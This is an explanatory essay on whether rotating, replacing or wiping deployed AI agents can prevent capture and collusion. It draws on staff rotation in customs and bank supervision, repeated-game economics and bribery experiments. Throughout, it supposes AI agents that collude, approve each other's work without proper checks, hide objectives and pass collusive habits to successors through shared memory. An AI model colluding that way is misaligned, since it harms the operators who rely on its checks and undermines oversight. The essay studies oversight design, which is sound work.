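# Would Rotating or Replacing Deployed AI Models Prevent Entrenchment and Collusion?

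## What rotation is for, and what replacing a model means

Rotation means replacing or reassigning the holder of a post at set intervals, whether or not anything is wrong. Customs services, police forces and bank regulators use it to keep their staff from growing too close to the people they deal with or oversee. Some researchers have proposed rotating AI models too, now that models approve payments, review code and check one another's work.

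A company might run its payments office with AI agents. An agent is a model running with instructions, tools and usually a memory, so that it can act over many steps. One agent matches invoices to orders, another approves payments, and a third audits a sample of the results. They have dealt with each other thousands of times, and they read from a shared file of notes on suppliers. Nobody has found anything wrong. The company has to decide whether to swap the agents every few months anyway or rely on replacement on suspicion, which means removing an agent from its post because of evidence of misconduct. It also has to decide what counts as swapping an agent, since the instructions, tools and memory can stay in place when the model is replaced.

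### Capture, collusion, entrenchment and hidden objectives

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees, which can happen without bribes. *Big bank regulators at risk of influence?* (2019), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes a "cultural" form of capture in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook through common schooling or experience. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes a possible case of capture at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of three federal bank regulators, where the case manager for a large bank could stay assigned to it indefinitely. Examiners from two banks' teams described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the banks that may have been improper. Several examiners also said that managers had overridden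 their assessments without adequate support. These accounts do not prove capture, and the FDIC objected that some findings seemed to rest on interviews alone.

Collusion is cooperation between parties that breaks the rules they work under and harms those they work for. In 2018, investigators and executives at India's Punjab National Bank accused a manager at a Mumbai branch of engineering about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions over six years, later with a young subordinate's help (The Japan Times, 2018). The bank normally rotated its staff, but this manager had stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017 (Daily Times). The government's response included instructing state-owned banks to make rotation a policy (Jha, *Govt tells PSBs to integrate banking systems, rotate staff as a policy*).

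Entrenchment means that the person or model holding a post has become hard to remove. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, a tenure that a U.S. Senate report puts at 48 years. He used the time to consolidate control of the bureau and commit substantial abuses of power, according to Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024). Congress later set a ten-year term, which Lawfare describes as a floor as well as a ceiling because it limits both the director and a president who would like a more pliable one. A minimum term matters for the payments office too, because anyone who can replace the auditing agent at will can remove one that finds too much.

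A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it and that its developers did not intend. The nearest human counterpart is a spy. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in late 1984, while she was a paralegal at the US Justice Department. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year and worked there as an analyst until the FBI arrested her in September 2001, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). CNN (2016) reported the FBI's view that she was already a fully recruited spy on her first day. No relationship inside the agency had turned her, so she would have kept her objective if the agency had transferred her to another desk.

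### Two benefits and two costs

Rotation most clearly disrupts partnerships. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of the literature on customs services, explains why. A trader who wants to bribe an officer has to guess whether the officer will take the money, do the favour in return, or report the attempt. Knowing the officer for years makes this easier to predict, so the trader is less certain when a new officer arrives. The trader also has less reason to invest in a relationship with an officer who will soon leave. By the same reasoning, rotation does little about an officer who extorts everyone, or a trader who will bribe whoever is on duty.

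Advocates also claim that rotation helps expose problems. A successor takes over the predecessor's files and open cases and may find anything wrong in them. The successor also has less reason to hide it, having had no part in the predecessor's decisions. A predecessor who foresees this may behave better from the start.

Rotation also has two drawbacks. First, it shortens officials' horizons, meaning how long they expect to hold a post and bear the results of their actions. U4 cites the argument that corrupt officials who do not know how lucrative their next station will be may take as much as they can from the present one. The problem is milder among honest officials, who have less reason to start work that will bring results after they leave. Second, rotation discards expertise and breaks useful ties along with corrupt ones. Customs work takes time to learn, and some of what an officer knows,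 such as the local cases, clients and routines, is of little use anywhere else.

Organisations that rotate staff have settled this trade-off in very different ways. Singapore posts civil servants for up to ten years, while five years is the most common period among the EU states in one study that U4 cites. Italy's customs agency uses shorter postings for riskier roles, and Ukraine at one point rotated the staff of its mobile anti-corruption customs units every month. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, both rotate their large-bank supervisors every five years. GAO urged the FDIC to rotate its case managers too, but the FDIC disagreed, replying that case managers were themselves a defence against capture and that other controls existed. GAO then conceded that a blanket rule could be onerous and narrowed its recommendation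 to the largest and most complex banks. It was still urging this in a 2026 letter, which American Banker covered in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

### The parts of a deployed agent

Replacing an official means replacing the whole person, whereas an AI agent has parts that can be replaced separately. *Define your agent*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent as a versioned configuration that combines a model with standing instructions, tools and skills. The model is one field in that configuration, so an operator can change it and leave the rest as it was.

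Six parts matter for rotation. The weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds. The instructions tell the agent what its job is. Its memory is the record of past events that it reads before it acts, and is separate from the weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that a developer can export, roll back to an earlier version or redact. Several agents can work from the same store of files at once, so shared records count as a separate part. The counterparts are the other agents and people that the agent deals with. The incentives are whatever the surrounding system rewards, such as clearing more payments per hour.

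Shared records can pass on ways of working as well as facts about suppliers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and memory stores and extracts patterns, including workflows that several agents have converged on. Such a workflow may be a sensible shortcut, or it may be a habit of approving each other's work without proper checks. Once the process has written it down, every later agent with access to the store can read it. Developers can choose to review changes to the store before they take effect.

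The table shows what happens to each part under four measures, assuming that the operator takes that one measure and nothing else.

| Part | New version, same developer | Different developer's model | Memory wipe | Change of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change, often after similar training | Change | Stay | Stay |
| Instructions | Stay | Stay, perhaps with rewording | Stay | Stay |
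| Own memory | Stays | Stays, if the operator carries the files over | Goes | Stays |
| Shared records | Stay | Stay | Stay, unless the wipe covers them | Stay |
| Counterparts | Stay | Stay | Stay, with their own memories | Change |
| Incentives | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The two left-hand measures differ in how closely the newcomer resembles its predecessor. A new version from the same developer belongs to the same model family, meaning models that one developer builds from shared or similar training, and it may share its predecessor's tendencies. A memory wipe produces a fresh agent, one that starts with no memory of earlier dealings, but its old partner may still remember them. No measure in the table changes the incentives. This matters because *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found in its experiments that replacing one of two colluding agents ended the pair's collusion only while the incentive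 to collude was absent.

### How a departing model differs from a departing official

When a customs officer leaves a border post, she takes her memory, habits and loyalties with her and leaves the paper files behind. When a company replaces a model, it removes the weights but can keep the memory. The successor can then read everything its predecessor wrote down about the job, so the company keeps much of the expertise it would lose by rotating a human employee. But the same files may record which kinds of invoice the auditing agent never questions. If the company wipes them to be safe, it loses that expertise too. It could edit them instead, since Anthropic's memory system logs which agent and session each entry came from, but this works only if someone can tell suspicious entries from useful ones.

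AI models also differ from human staff in that they can be copied. One set of weights can fill all three posts in the payments office, and posts at thousands of other companies, at the same time. Moving a copy to another copy's post changes its partners and perhaps its memory, but not the tendencies that come from training, which all the copies share. An upgrade can replace every holder of every post overnight. A company that upgrades all its agents together keeps only the written record of how things worked before, whereas a ministry that rotates its staff normally keeps some people who remember.

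A model's retirement does not have to be permanent either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A developer that keeps the weights can run the old model again on a past case and compare its answer with the successor's, which a bank cannot do with a retired manager.

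### The proposal to rotate AI models

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the tools people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance. It lists staff rotation under governance, beside declarations, open data and oversight bodies. It includes rotation to counter "cognitive capture", in which regulators who deal with an industry for long enough adopt its way of thinking without noticing.

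They then look for the counterpart of each tool in systems of many AI agents. For rotation, they name three things an operator could rotate: the model's version, the partners it interacts with, and the set-up that oversees it. Operators could restart agents from new random seeds, retrain them on fresh data, or move them between pools of tasks. They could also rotate the overseeing agents, so that these do not become too closely fitted to known patterns of collusion. Idowu and colleagues expect that collusion would then lose the stability it needs, and that agents would have less time to learn the weak points of a fixed overseer.

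Two related ideas fall under market design. One is constant turnover, in which new agents enter, poor performers leave, and the operator shuffles the rest between groups, so that agents that never learned the collusive strategy keep arriving. The other is mixing models from different developers, because copies of a single model are more likely to settle on the same course without communicating.

Idowu and colleagues do not test this mapping, and they call their analysis "primarily conceptual and taxonomic rather than empirical". Changing partners separates a pair of agents roughly as a transfer separates an officer from a trader, but changing the model version fits the mapping less well. Cognitive capture changes a person's outlook, and removing the person removes that outlook. But if an agent's weights stay fixed while it is deployed, any outlook it picks up on the job is kept in its memory,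 and a new version that reads the same memory may adopt that outlook at once.

Rotation may also interfere with other tools that Idowu and colleagues list. Sanctions and leniency work only if an offender has a future in which to suffer or benefit from them, and Idowu and colleagues worry that agents have no such future, because anyone can easily copy or reset them. In their example, a developer responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with one per cent of its parameters shifted. An operator that replaces every agent each quarter does something similar on purpose, since an agent that will be gone within three months has little reputation to lose. The paper doesn't resolve this conflict, and Idowu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they treat each tool largely in isolation.

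### How often developers already replace models

If the payments company rents its models from the large developers, it will not keep the same weights for long, whatever it decides. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. Claude Opus 4.1, whose identifier is dated 5 August 2025, retired exactly a year later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months, until 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January 2027. For most models still in service, Anthropic gives only an earliest retirement date, about a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

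OpenAI retires its models slightly more slowly. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, each after about sixteen months. Some models last longer, such as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 that will remain available until January 2027. Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement no earlier than 16 October 2026, sixteen months after its release in June 2025. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance concerns require it, which is the closest these schedules come to allowing replacement on suspicion.

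Developers release new versions much faster than they retire old ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support periods. A company that wanted a new version from the same family every couple of months could often get one.

Developers retire models for reasons other than oversight. Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new releases, and it counts the burden on users who value a particular model among the downsides. Retirement still resembles rotation in form, because it replaces the model in a role whether or not anything is wrong, on dates that customers know well in advance. It corresponds to the first column of the table. The developer recommends another of its own models as the successor, and the customer transfers its instructions, memory files and shared records to the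 new model.

Calendar time may be the wrong measure for rotation, even though a year or sixteen months is short compared with a bank supervisor's five years. For small banks, the FDIC counts examinations instead. According to American Banker, an examiner in charge may not stay for more than two consecutive examinations of the same bank. The agents in the payments office could have more than two dealings with each other within minutes of starting work. Whether replacing them every few months is soon enough depends on how many dealings two agents need to form a partnership, and on what sustains it afterwards.

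## How repeated dealings sustain collusion, and when turnover breaks it

Two parties who expect to deal with each other again can reward loyalty to a corrupt arrangement and punish betrayal. Economists have worked out how much future interaction this requires, mostly by studying sellers who collude to keep prices high. The same reasoning applies to an approving agent and an auditing agent that are lenient with each other, provided that each gains from the arrangement and could make a larger one-time gain by breaking it.

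### The basic condition

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues start with two firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost. If the firms compete, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. Suppose instead that both charge the monopoly price and split equally the 100 it earns them per period. Each expects that if it ever undercuts its rival, the rival will price at cost from then on. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy and usually credit it to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971).

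The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a payoff one period later counts today. A firm that keeps colluding receives 50 now, 50d in the next period, 50d² in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − d). A firm that undercuts very slightly takes the whole 100 now and nothing afterwards. Colluding is at least as good as undercutting when

50/(1 − d) ≥ 100, which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2.

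Undercutting brings a firm an extra 50 today and costs it 50 in every later period, so collusion holds if the firm values all the later periods together at least as much as one period today. Because the immediate gain equals the loss in each later period, the size of the profit doesn't affect this condition. The threat to respond by pricing at cost is credible, because once one firm does so, the other can do no better than follow. The firms don't need to communicate, which is why Ivaldi and colleagues call the collusion tacit.

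### How much turnover it takes

Now suppose that after each period each seller has a chance r of losing its post to a newcomer who always competes, and that the two chances are independent. This weakens collusion in two ways. A seller may not be there to collect its future share, and if it is, it may face a newcomer who refuses to share. The arrangement reaches the next period only if both sellers stay, which has probability (1 − r)². A share of next period's profit is therefore worth d(1 − r)² of a share today, and the condition becomes

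d(1 − r)² ≥ 1/2.

If d = 0.95, collusion survives as long as (1 − r)² is at least 0.526. Turnover therefore breaks it only if r exceeds about 27% per period, which means the average seller stays for fewer than four periods. Greater patience barely helps the sellers, since even with d = 1, collusion would break at any rate above 29%.

The table repeats the calculation for other arrangements, keeping d at 0.95.

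| Who colludes | Who faces replacement | Rate per dealing above which collusion breaks | Average stay at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties | One of them | 47% | 2.1 dealings |
| Two parties | Both | 27% | 3.6 dealings |
| Two parties who cannot always detect cheating | Both | 13% | 7.5 dealings |
| Three parties | All | 11% | 9.0 dealings |

The top row fits a customs officer who moves on while the trader stays. The third row builds on a case in which each firm sees only its own sales and demand sometimes vanishes, here in 30% of periods. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or a rival cut its price. It has to start a price war in both cases, or its rival could cheat and blame the market. In the bottom row, each party has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the rest. Turnover is therefore most effective against larger rings whose members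 cannot see what the others are doing.

A period in these formulas is one dealing, regardless of how much time passes between dealings. Two agents that set prices every hour have 8,760 dealings a year. If an operator replaces each of them once a year on average, at random times, r is about 0.011%, and the lowest discount factor that supports collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.5001. The operator would have to replace each agent every three or four hours to break the collusion through turnover alone. Collusion between an officer and a trader who brings in one shipment a quarter is easier to disrupt, but transferring the officer once a year gives an r of only 25%, well below the 47% in the table.

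Making dealings less frequent can disrupt collusion, as turnover can. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk, which raises the gain from undercutting in each auction and delays any retaliation until the next one. If d is 0.95 per month, two sellers who meet only every fourteen months cannot collude. Shortening one side's horizon can also weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient AI agents priced 22% above the competitive level, but only 10% above when one of them was short-sighted.

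The formula assumes that a newcomer keeps competing forever. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider an outside firm that sometimes enters for a single period, competes, and leaves. The incumbents earn nothing in that period and then resume colluding. With d = 0.95, they can sustain collusion unless the chance of such a visit in each period is about 95% or higher. Likewise, an initially honest newcomer that joined the collusion after one dealing would do little to stop it.

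### What a known final date does

With a publicly known replacement date, unlike with random replacement, sellers know which dealing will be their last. In theory, this prevents collusion completely. Both sellers undercut in the final dealing because they have no future dealings to protect. They foresee this in the dealing before, where loyalty would therefore earn them nothing, so they undercut then too. The same argument, which economists call backward induction, applies to each earlier dealing, back to the first. By this reasoning, announcing a retirement date a year ahead would prevent collusion between sellers who deal hourly, even though random yearly replacement would not.

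People do not behave this way in the laboratory. Researchers usually test the theory with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperating represents keeping to the collusive arrangement, although in the laboratory it harms no outsiders.

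Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games and was randomly re-paired before each. Games lasted four rounds for some students and eight for others, and everyone knew the length in advance. In eight-round games with little temptation to defect, cooperation in the opening round rose with experience to nearly 90%. Cooperation in the last round dwindled, and the breakdown gradually came earlier, after about six rounds in early games and four or five in late ones. By the thirtieth game it had still not reached the opening round.

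Embrey and colleagues explain much of the variation in opening moves by how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. By their formula, a player needs about 85% confidence in four-round games with a strong temptation to defect, where opening cooperation fell over time, but only 19% in eight-round games with little temptation. They also designed a long game with strong temptation and a short game with weak temptation to require the same confidence, and opening cooperation was similar in both. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain from it, rather than because they cannot reason back through so many rounds, as is commonly thought.

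With still more practice, the unravelling may stop. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the game as the days passed, then its timing settled after about a week. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating until late in the game even when this cost them money. A learning model suggested that a large enough minority of such players could halt the unravelling for good.

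An announced replacement date may therefore disrupt only the end of a collusive relationship. The evidence comes from people playing games of ten rounds or fewer, so it is a weak guide to how agents behave over thousands of dealings. But it does show that collusion can form even when the end date is known.

### Organisations that outlast their members

Backward induction also requires a last dealing that everyone shares. Most organisations never have one, because members leave at different times and each departing member works beside colleagues who will stay. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with finite careers cooperate more if the organisation has no end.

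At a hypothetical customs post, three officers take bribes and cover for one another. Each serves three years, and one leaves every January. An officer in her final year has no future bribes to lose, so the others let her keep her share without the risk of covering for them. The two junior officers still do the covering, because anyone who refuses will forfeit that easy final year. After three years every officer has been replaced, but the arrangement continues. In Cremer's own application, it can similarly be optimal to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks.

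*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) generalised the result. Whatever game they play, members of an organisation can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if they stay long enough and overlap for long enough. Frequent rotation shortens both periods, but their length is again measured in dealings, which software agents can complete very quickly.

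Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, object to how overlapping generations models of organizations define equilibrium. They argue that if beliefs are rational, a later generation in the same situation as the founders must do as well as the founders did. This limits the punishments that can sustain an arrangement, because a generation that inherits a feud could reasonably expect to start afresh.

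Newcomers also have to know what happened before they came. In *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (2001) drop the assumption that newcomers saw it and study what communication can do instead. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) suggests that a message from a predecessor can matter a good deal. Players in a line each chose once whether to help the person before them, at some cost, and then depended on the next person for help. Each would earn 50 guilders if everyone helped and 30 if nobody did. Players saw all earlier choices, and a lottery decided when the line ended, so nobody knew whether they were last.

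Only 5 of 31 players helped. Most of those who wrote down a full strategy planned never to help, whatever the others had done. The researchers then gave new players a recommendation from an earlier participant to help if everyone before them had helped, and otherwise to refuse. Of these 30 players, 11 helped. The difference is only marginally significant, with four lines of players in each condition, but about half of the new players wrote strategies that depended on their predecessors' choices.

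The recommended rule also broke down easily. When Offerman and colleagues simulated long lines of players using the written strategies, helping fell from 37% to 7%, because a single refusal led everyone who followed the rule to refuse as well. Successive AI agents could similarly rely on a note in a memory file to collude, and one successor that ignored the note might end the collusion.

*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tested whether staggered departures protect cooperation by comparing two-member organisations that replaced one member at a time with others that replaced both together. Newcomers who joined a remaining member responded to the organisation's history, as the theory predicts, but cooperation was not substantially higher with staggered replacement. An operator trying to break collusion would therefore have gained little by replacing both members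 together.

### Norms among strangers

Idowu and colleagues propose, among other measures, shuffling AI agents' partners, which ought to prevent the personal loyalty that a colluding pair relies on. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can cooperate without such loyalty, even when members know only what happened in their own dealings. The threat that cheating will spread deters members from starting. A member who is cheated starts cheating every later partner, those partners do the same, and eventually the collapse of cooperation reaches the person who began it.

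In these models, as the slides *Lecture 16* (2023) describe them, an even number of players share a discount factor and are randomly paired each period to play the prisoner's dilemma. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that sufficiently patient players can then cooperate, no matter how much they could gain by defecting or lose by meeting a defector. The result still holds when players occasionally make mistakes. This matters because Kandori's model excludes noise altogether, as Fudenberg and Wolitzky note in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*.

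Records make such a norm easier to keep. Kandori's players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically. The labels let them punish offenders without punishing everyone else. Colluding agents could use a shared file in the same way, by recording which auditors have queried an invoice that the others would have let through.

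In both models, the same players stay forever and only the pairings change. The models therefore give reason to doubt that shuffling a fixed pool of agents prevents collusion, but they are much less informative about bringing in outsiders. Contagion may even help an honest outsider break up collusion. In the simplest version of the model, one newcomer who refuses to collude makes the collusive norm collapse across the whole pool, just as a cheat would.

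### Newcomers who inherit a bad reputation

New people may also turn corrupt without anyone recruiting them. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models clients who can offer an agent, such as an official or contractor, either a valuable task that requires trust or a safer, less valuable one. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and opportunists cheat when they benefit from it. Clients only sometimes learn of an agent's past cheating, and they cannot tell how long the agent has been in the job. They therefore judge an agent with no known offences partly by the whole group's record.

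In a 1993 working paper, Tirole models a single period in which cheating is so lucrative that every opportunist does it. The temptation then disappears, but the opportunists have tainted their records and have little to gain from reforming. Clients know that many agents who look clean are not, so they offer everyone the safer task. An agent who arrives in the next period has done nothing wrong but cannot prove it. Honesty would go unrewarded for a long time, so a new opportunist cheats too. The next arrivals join a group that is no cleaner than before, and corruption continues long after the people who started it have left. A crackdown that lasts only one period can fail for the same reason.

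This trap depends on slow replacement. Suppose that 30% of agents are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. Suppose also that clients discover a tainted record half the time and trust an agent only if they are at least 80% sure it will behave honestly. If 10% of agents leave each period, Tirole's formula implies that clients will distrust even agents with clean records for nine periods, even if every new opportunist behaves honestly. If half leave each period, the distrust lasts only one period. Waiting one period can be worthwhile for an honest newcomer, so the group can escape the trap, although it may not.

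Tirole applies the same reasoning to a firm that has lost its reputation for quality. If the firm relies on resignations and on firing the dishonest workers it catches, it may never recover. Its only chance is to dismiss the whole workforce, including honest workers, if it can afford to. This supports wholesale replacement much more strongly than the experiment on two-member organisations does, and an operator can replace a set of AI agents far more cheaply than a firm can replace its staff. In Tirole's model, newcomers suffer because clients cannot tell them from veterans, so an operator could remove much of the suspicion by publishing the date of the change.

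### New player or old strategy

The turnover formula assumes that every newcomer competes. In Cremer's and Kandori's models of organisations that outlast their members, newcomers instead adopt the existing arrangement because they know about it and expect others to keep to it. In Tirole's model, newcomers inherit no arrangement, but other people's suspicion of them pushes them to behave as their predecessors did.

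The formula can allow for this. Let q be the chance that a newcomer competes, and suppose that otherwise it carries on as its predecessor did. Suppose also that the agents pursue their firms' profits, which continue whoever holds the post, so that an agent's own departure no longer shortens the horizon that matters. The condition for collusion becomes

d(1 − qr)² ≥ 1/2.

With d = 0.95, the product qr now has to exceed 27%. If every newcomer competes, this is the same threshold as before. If only one newcomer in ten competes, collusion would still be profitable even if the firms replaced both agents after every dealing. Before choosing how often to rotate its agents, an operator therefore needs to know whether a successor will behave as a new player or continue its predecessor's strategy.

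## Does moving officials break corrupt relationships?

Governments have long moved officials on the assumption that a newcomer will not continue the predecessor's arrangements. Imperial China's "rule of avoidance" barred officials from governing their home province, and the court also transferred them between posts. *Moving “Umbrella”* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2018) traces China's present system of transferring city and provincial leaders to that practice, which was mainly meant to stop officials from plotting with local elites against the ruler. The Ottoman empire also rotated officials, according to U4, and the New York City Police Department began doing so in the 1970s to curb corruption.

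A German federal directive on preventing corruption, issued in June 1998, requires federal employees in the most exposed areas, such as public procurement, to rotate every five years. The Revised Arusha Declaration, which members of the World Customs Organisation adopted in 2003, recommends rotating customs officers' assignments and allocating inspections to them at random, but relocating staff regularly only "in certain circumstances". By 2016, 13 of 20 countries had told a G20 working group that their customs services rotated staff. Among EU border agencies, Estonia's and Lithuania's made relocation compulsory only for high-ranking officials, while Poland's and Bulgaria's exempted those officials.

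Randomly assigning officers to shipments should disrupt corrupt arrangements more than relocating officers does. An officer who moves every five years may deal with the same trader hundreds of times before leaving, whereas random assignment can give the trader a different officer for each shipment.

### Bribing a stranger

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the German policy in a laboratory at the University of Bonn and later appeared in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Half of the participants played firms and half played public officials, but the instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

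In each round, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers even if the official rejected it. If she accepted, she received three times the amount offered. She then chose between an honest option, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.

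Suppose a firm offers an official a bribe of 6 talers. If she accepts and returns the favour, both finish the round with 48. If she takes the money and chooses the honest option, she finishes with 54 and the firm with 28. Without a bribe, both would have had 36. Leaving aside the small risk of discovery, the firm should offer the bribe only if it thinks she is at least 40% likely to deliver. An official who will not knowingly meet this firm again has no financial reason to deliver, because doing so costs her 6 talers and the firm cannot enforce the deal. In a fixed pair, cheating the firm still earns her 6 talers in that round, but it costs her 12 in every later round if the firm stops bribing her.

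Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new participants, whom the computer randomly re-paired each round. Everyone knew the game would last 30 rounds, so strict backward induction predicts no bribery, even in fixed pairs. As in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, people did not behave as predicted.

| Average over 30 rounds | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round | Change |
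|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 | −44% |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |
| Earnings per person per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 | +9% |

Firms and officials both contributed to the fall. Firms that faced a new official each round offered no bribe in two thirds of rounds. Officials who were offered a bribe rejected it about as often as officials in fixed pairs did, but they were less likely to choose the corrupt option, so firms could rely on them less.

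Some trust between strangers survived rotation. After an official had done a firm a favour, the firm's next offer was on average 1.20 talers higher than after an honest decision, even though the next official was usually someone else. In fixed pairs the difference was 3.43 talers. Firms apparently treated one official's conduct as evidence about the rest, so a few corrupt officials can encourage bribes to their colleagues, and a few honest ones can discourage them.

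### When bribers keep offering

Later experiments also found that rotation reduced corrupt decisions, but their results differ on whether it deters bribers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery experiments in both countries. In each, officials who had taken a bribe from a stranger returned the favour less often than those in fixed pairs. German participants playing firms seem to have expected this, since they bribed strangers less often and offered them less. Among Chinese participants, the effect on bribers was not statistically significant.

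Bühren discusses norms of trust and reciprocity as a possible reason. U4 summarises his argument in terms of *guanxi*, strong social ties that may lead a Chinese firm to expect a favour in return even from an official it does not know. The difference between the countries may also be smaller than it appears, because finding a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. If Bühren's explanation is right, bribers in some places will keep paying officials they do not know until enough bribers have been cheated.

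Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour for a bribe. Rotation left the share of firms offering bribes unchanged, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Abbink found the reverse, with fewer offers and unchanged rejection rates. The commitment could explain why offers held steady, since a firm no longer has to worry that a stranger will pocket the money. It cannot explain why officials turned more bribes down, so rotation must also work through something other than the fear of being cheated. Fisar and colleagues found the behaviour consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it.

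These experiments simplify rotation in ways that probably make it look better than it is in practice. Abbink's participants were anonymous and learned nothing about what other pairs did, whereas a trader can ask others about a new customs officer, who stays for years rather than one round. Abbink also left out the expense of retraining staff and the loss of their familiarity with the work.

The laboratory experiment also did not include intermediaries. U4 describes a theoretical model by Bayar in which rotation can increase corruption when intermediaries stay put while officials move. An individual trader may find it too expensive to befriend each new officer, but a customs broker can pay that cost once and sell the connection to many clients, which makes each corrupt deal cheaper. Bayar's remedy is to rotate officials so often that even a broker cannot recover the cost.

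### What longer tenure does to public contracts

Field evidence is harder to gather because corruption is secret. Abbink adds that governments usually act after a scandal, when officials are being more careful anyway. In Moldova, the customs service moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. The service reported that after it replaced 80% of the staff at its Cahul office, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. In a Kenyan survey of 107 people working in customs, 70% agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection. U4 reports both results, but neither separates the effect of rotation from that of other changes at the time. U4 also cites a 2017 literature review that found no quantitative or ethnographic field studies of staff rotation.

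The best evidence on long tenure comes from Italian mayors, who are replaced by voters rather than on a rotation schedule. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) examined 28,058 public works auctions between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a percentage discount on the highest price the town would pay, so a smaller winning discount means a more expensive project.

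Coviello and Gagliarducci compared towns where the incumbent mayor narrowly won another term with towns where a challenger narrowly beat the incumbent. Luck largely decides such elections, so the towns should otherwise be alike. Comparing all long-serving mayors with new ones would be misleading, because voters may re-elect the mayors who manage contracts well. One more term in office reduced the number of bidders by 11.5% and the winning bidder's discount by 5.7%. It also made a local firm 5% more likely to win, and raised the share of a mayor's contracts going to the firm that won the most by 25.6%. The extra cost was modest, at about €3,400 on an average project of €540,000.

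A second comparison gave similar results. In March 1993, Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms already served, so mayors first elected shortly before the reform could stay one term longer than those first elected shortly after it. An additional term reduced the number of bidders by 16.7% and the discount by 9.9%, and raised the largest firm's share by 36.7%. The estimated effect on local firms was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

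The limit bound some second-term mayors and not others, so Coviello and Gagliarducci could also separate the time a mayor had served from the time remaining. Their results concern time served, which is what matters for building relationships. Two of their findings suggest that experienced mayors were not paying more to get better contractors. Each extra term delayed project completion by about a month, and longer-serving mayors generally also paid more for goods and services, whose quality is more standardised than that of public works.

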